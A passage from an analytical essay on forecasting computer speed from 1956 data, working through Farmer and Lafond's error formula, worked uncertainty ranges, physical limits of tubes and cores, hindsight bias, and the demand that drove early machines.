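- **The estimated drift is wrong.** An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies this average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The result is *K*²τ²/*m*.

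Past shocks affect the estimated drift and future shocks affect the outcome. Since the two are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

This confirms Farmer and Lafond's formula. The derivation also shows why the choice of machines mattered so much. The average of a series of yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between cancel out.

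For a forecast from 1956 to 2011 based on ten yearly changes, τ is 55 and *m* is 10. The bracket, τ + τ²/*m*, is 55 + 3,025/10, or 357.5, so the standard error is √357.5, or about 18.9, times the size of a typical yearly shock. About 85 percent of the variance comes from the uncertain drift and the rest from new shocks, so a longer record would have improved the forecast more than anything else.

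The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same ten changes. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), here 9/7, and by using Student's *t* distribution, in which large errors are more likely than in a normal distribution.

What remains is a value for *K*. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. On average, *K* is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, which gives 0.27 for a technology improving by 33 percent a year. Using these two numbers, the forecast from 1956 looks like this:

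| Years ahead | Central forecast of growth | Standard error (as a factor) | Range within one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 to 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 3.4 | 8 to 90 |
| 20 | 730 | 8 | 90 to 5,900 |
| 55 | 75 million | 167 | 450,000 to 12.5 billion |

A 95 percent range for growth by 2011, calculated with Student's distribution, runs from about 700-fold to 8 trillion-fold. The actual growth, about 6 million-fold, is well within that range. The range is too wide to be useful for predicting a particular machine, but it excludes the possibility that computers would stay roughly as fast as they were. On these assumptions, the chance of at least a thousandfold increase was about 97 percent, and the chance of at least a millionfold increase was nearly 80 percent.

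The ten-year forecast was less accurate than the 55-year one. The CDC 6600 of 1965 was 250 to 430 times as fast as the 704, far above the forecast's upper end of 90 times. Large computers improved faster than the trend at first, and the comparison for 2011 uses a personal computer chip, which lowers the total growth measured.

These probabilities imply too much certainty, for several reasons. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, because few of their data series were long enough to test further. They found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors grow faster than the simple formula predicts. With the correlation they measured for transistors, the standard error for 2011 rises from 18.9 to 21.8 times *K*. They also excluded 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement.

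The largest problem is the value of *K*, 0.27, which comes from experience with other technologies, most of it from after 1956. The five machines in Weik's survey vary much more and imply a *K* of about 0.66. With only these machines, the standard error for 2011 is a factor of about 600,000, and there is a 14 percent chance of no growth. This forecast is probably too pessimistic, because much of the variation comes from comparing a business machine like UNIVAC I with scientific ones, but a forecaster with only the survey would have had trouble ruling it out.

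More information about the industry might not have helped much. Another method predicts cost from the total number of units that manufacturers have produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that in the vast majority of cases they err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Reasons to distrust the trend

A sceptic in 1956 could have said that no technology had ever improved so fast for so long. The evidence mostly supports this. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, only five improved by more than 12 percent a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. In 1956 all five were either new or not yet invented. The other 48, which include plastics, metals, electricity and household appliances, are a better guide to what someone could have learned from experience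 at the time. Even at 12 percent a year, the top of the range for those 48, computers would have become only about 830 times as fast by 2011.

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimates that mechanical and electromechanical calculators had improved a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, measured by the speed that $1,000 could buy. If that is right, performance had already grown exponentially for four decades, doubling every four years. Nordhaus's data show much slower progress before the war. Gray's estimate falls in between, with a doubling every seven years until 1960. Continuing Moravec's pre-war rate from 1955 to 2011 gives a factor of 16,000, and Gray's gives 256. Both are far too low, so nobody could have predicted the later growth from the older machines alone.

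The sceptic could also have pointed to physical limits. Bauer (1956), in *Modern Large-Scale Computer System Design*, reported that designers generally agreed that ordinary magnetic cores could not support memory cycles much shorter than 4 microseconds. The IBM 704's cycle was 12 microseconds, so this limit would have let core memory become only about three times as fast. If memory speed improved at the rate of the five addition times, it would reach the limit in little more than three years.

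Vacuum tubes may have been near their limit too. UNIVAC II, which was due in 1956 and still did its arithmetic with tubes, had the same pulse rate and addition time as UNIVAC I of 1951. Anyone who assumed that computers would always use tubes and cores should have expected the trend to end around 1960.

But Bauer did not draw that conclusion. He expected a magnetic device called the "film wafer" to shorten access times, although he thought its weak signals and reliability would be serious obstacles. On operating speeds, he wrote that "no important trends are in evidence here except the obvious one", which was that each newly announced scientific computer drastically reduced computing times. So at least one specialist had noticed the pattern by June 1956, but he did not calculate a rate.

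### Hindsight bias

Anyone who makes this forecast today knows the answer and can easily choose data that lead to it. Armstrong and colleagues advise people who judge old predictions to ignore everything they know about later events. That is difficult here, because the choice of five fast electronic machines, addition times and a logarithmic scale already reflects a view of what matters. Someone in 1956 might just as reasonably have plotted the number of tubes, the hours between breakdowns or the price of a whole installation.

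One safeguard is to choose a rule for extrapolating without looking at the results. The simplest rule is to use the whole period in Weik's survey, from ENIAC to the 704. This gives a doubling every 2.2 years for additions, which turned out to be a good forecast, and every 2.5 years for multiplications, which was better still. Neither choice requires knowledge of what happened later, but other sensible choices gave forecasts that were wrong by factors of millions, and nobody would now write about those forecasts.

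In 1956, enthusiasm about a new technology was poor evidence of how it would develop, as nuclear and solar power show. Both were new and promising that year, when the first commercial nuclear power plant opened and a solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity. According to Farmer and Lafond, solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013 after inflation, while nuclear electricity had generally become two to three times as expensive. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by roughly a factor of three. For computers, there was better evidence in the form of a decade of measured improvement, but a decade is short compared with the 55 years that followed.

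A forecast of computing speed does not have to name the inventions behind it, so one made in 1956 did not need to anticipate the integrated circuit, which did not yet exist. Hindsight can also make the growth seem less foreseeable than it was, because people now know that it depended on that invention. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law a highly successful "non-causal model", one that continues a trend without explaining it. A projection from Weik's figures would have been the same kind of model, but based on a much shorter record.

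### Reasons to expect more growth

A forecaster in 1956 had evidence beyond the trend. The limits that Bauer described applied to particular components, and IBM had already built a calculator with transistors instead of tubes. The calculator was an early engineering model, so engineers could expect to improve it.

Customers were also willing to pay for speed. The armed forces paid for three of the five machines in the projection: ENIAC, IAS and NORC. According to *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, the Army contracted for the IAS computer, with additional support from the Navy and the Air Force, and machines at six other laboratories followed its design. The first UNIVAC I went to the Census Bureau. These customers had problems that no existing computer could solve in a reasonable time, and they did not need the machines to earn a profit.

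Orders for new machines show that this demand was continuing. Bauer listed LARC, due in 1958, with an addition time of 4 microseconds. The line through the five older machines gives 5.1 microseconds for that year, so LARC was planned to be slightly faster than the trend. Bauer also reported that Los Alamos had asked for bids on a computer that could add in less than one microsecond, including memory access. The line does not reach one microsecond until about 1963, even without memory access, but IBM planned to deliver Stretch, its response to the request, in 1960.

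None of this was a reason to expect 55 more years of growth. Military budgets could shrink, and the change from tubes to transistors might have brought one large gain followed by stagnation. A cautious forecaster could have assumed that speed would grow by 33 percent a year for only ten more years, and that growth would then slow to the 2.4 percent a year of the early twentieth century. Under that assumption, computers would still have become about 80 times as fast by 2011, or about 1,700 times as fast if the rapid growth had lasted twenty years.
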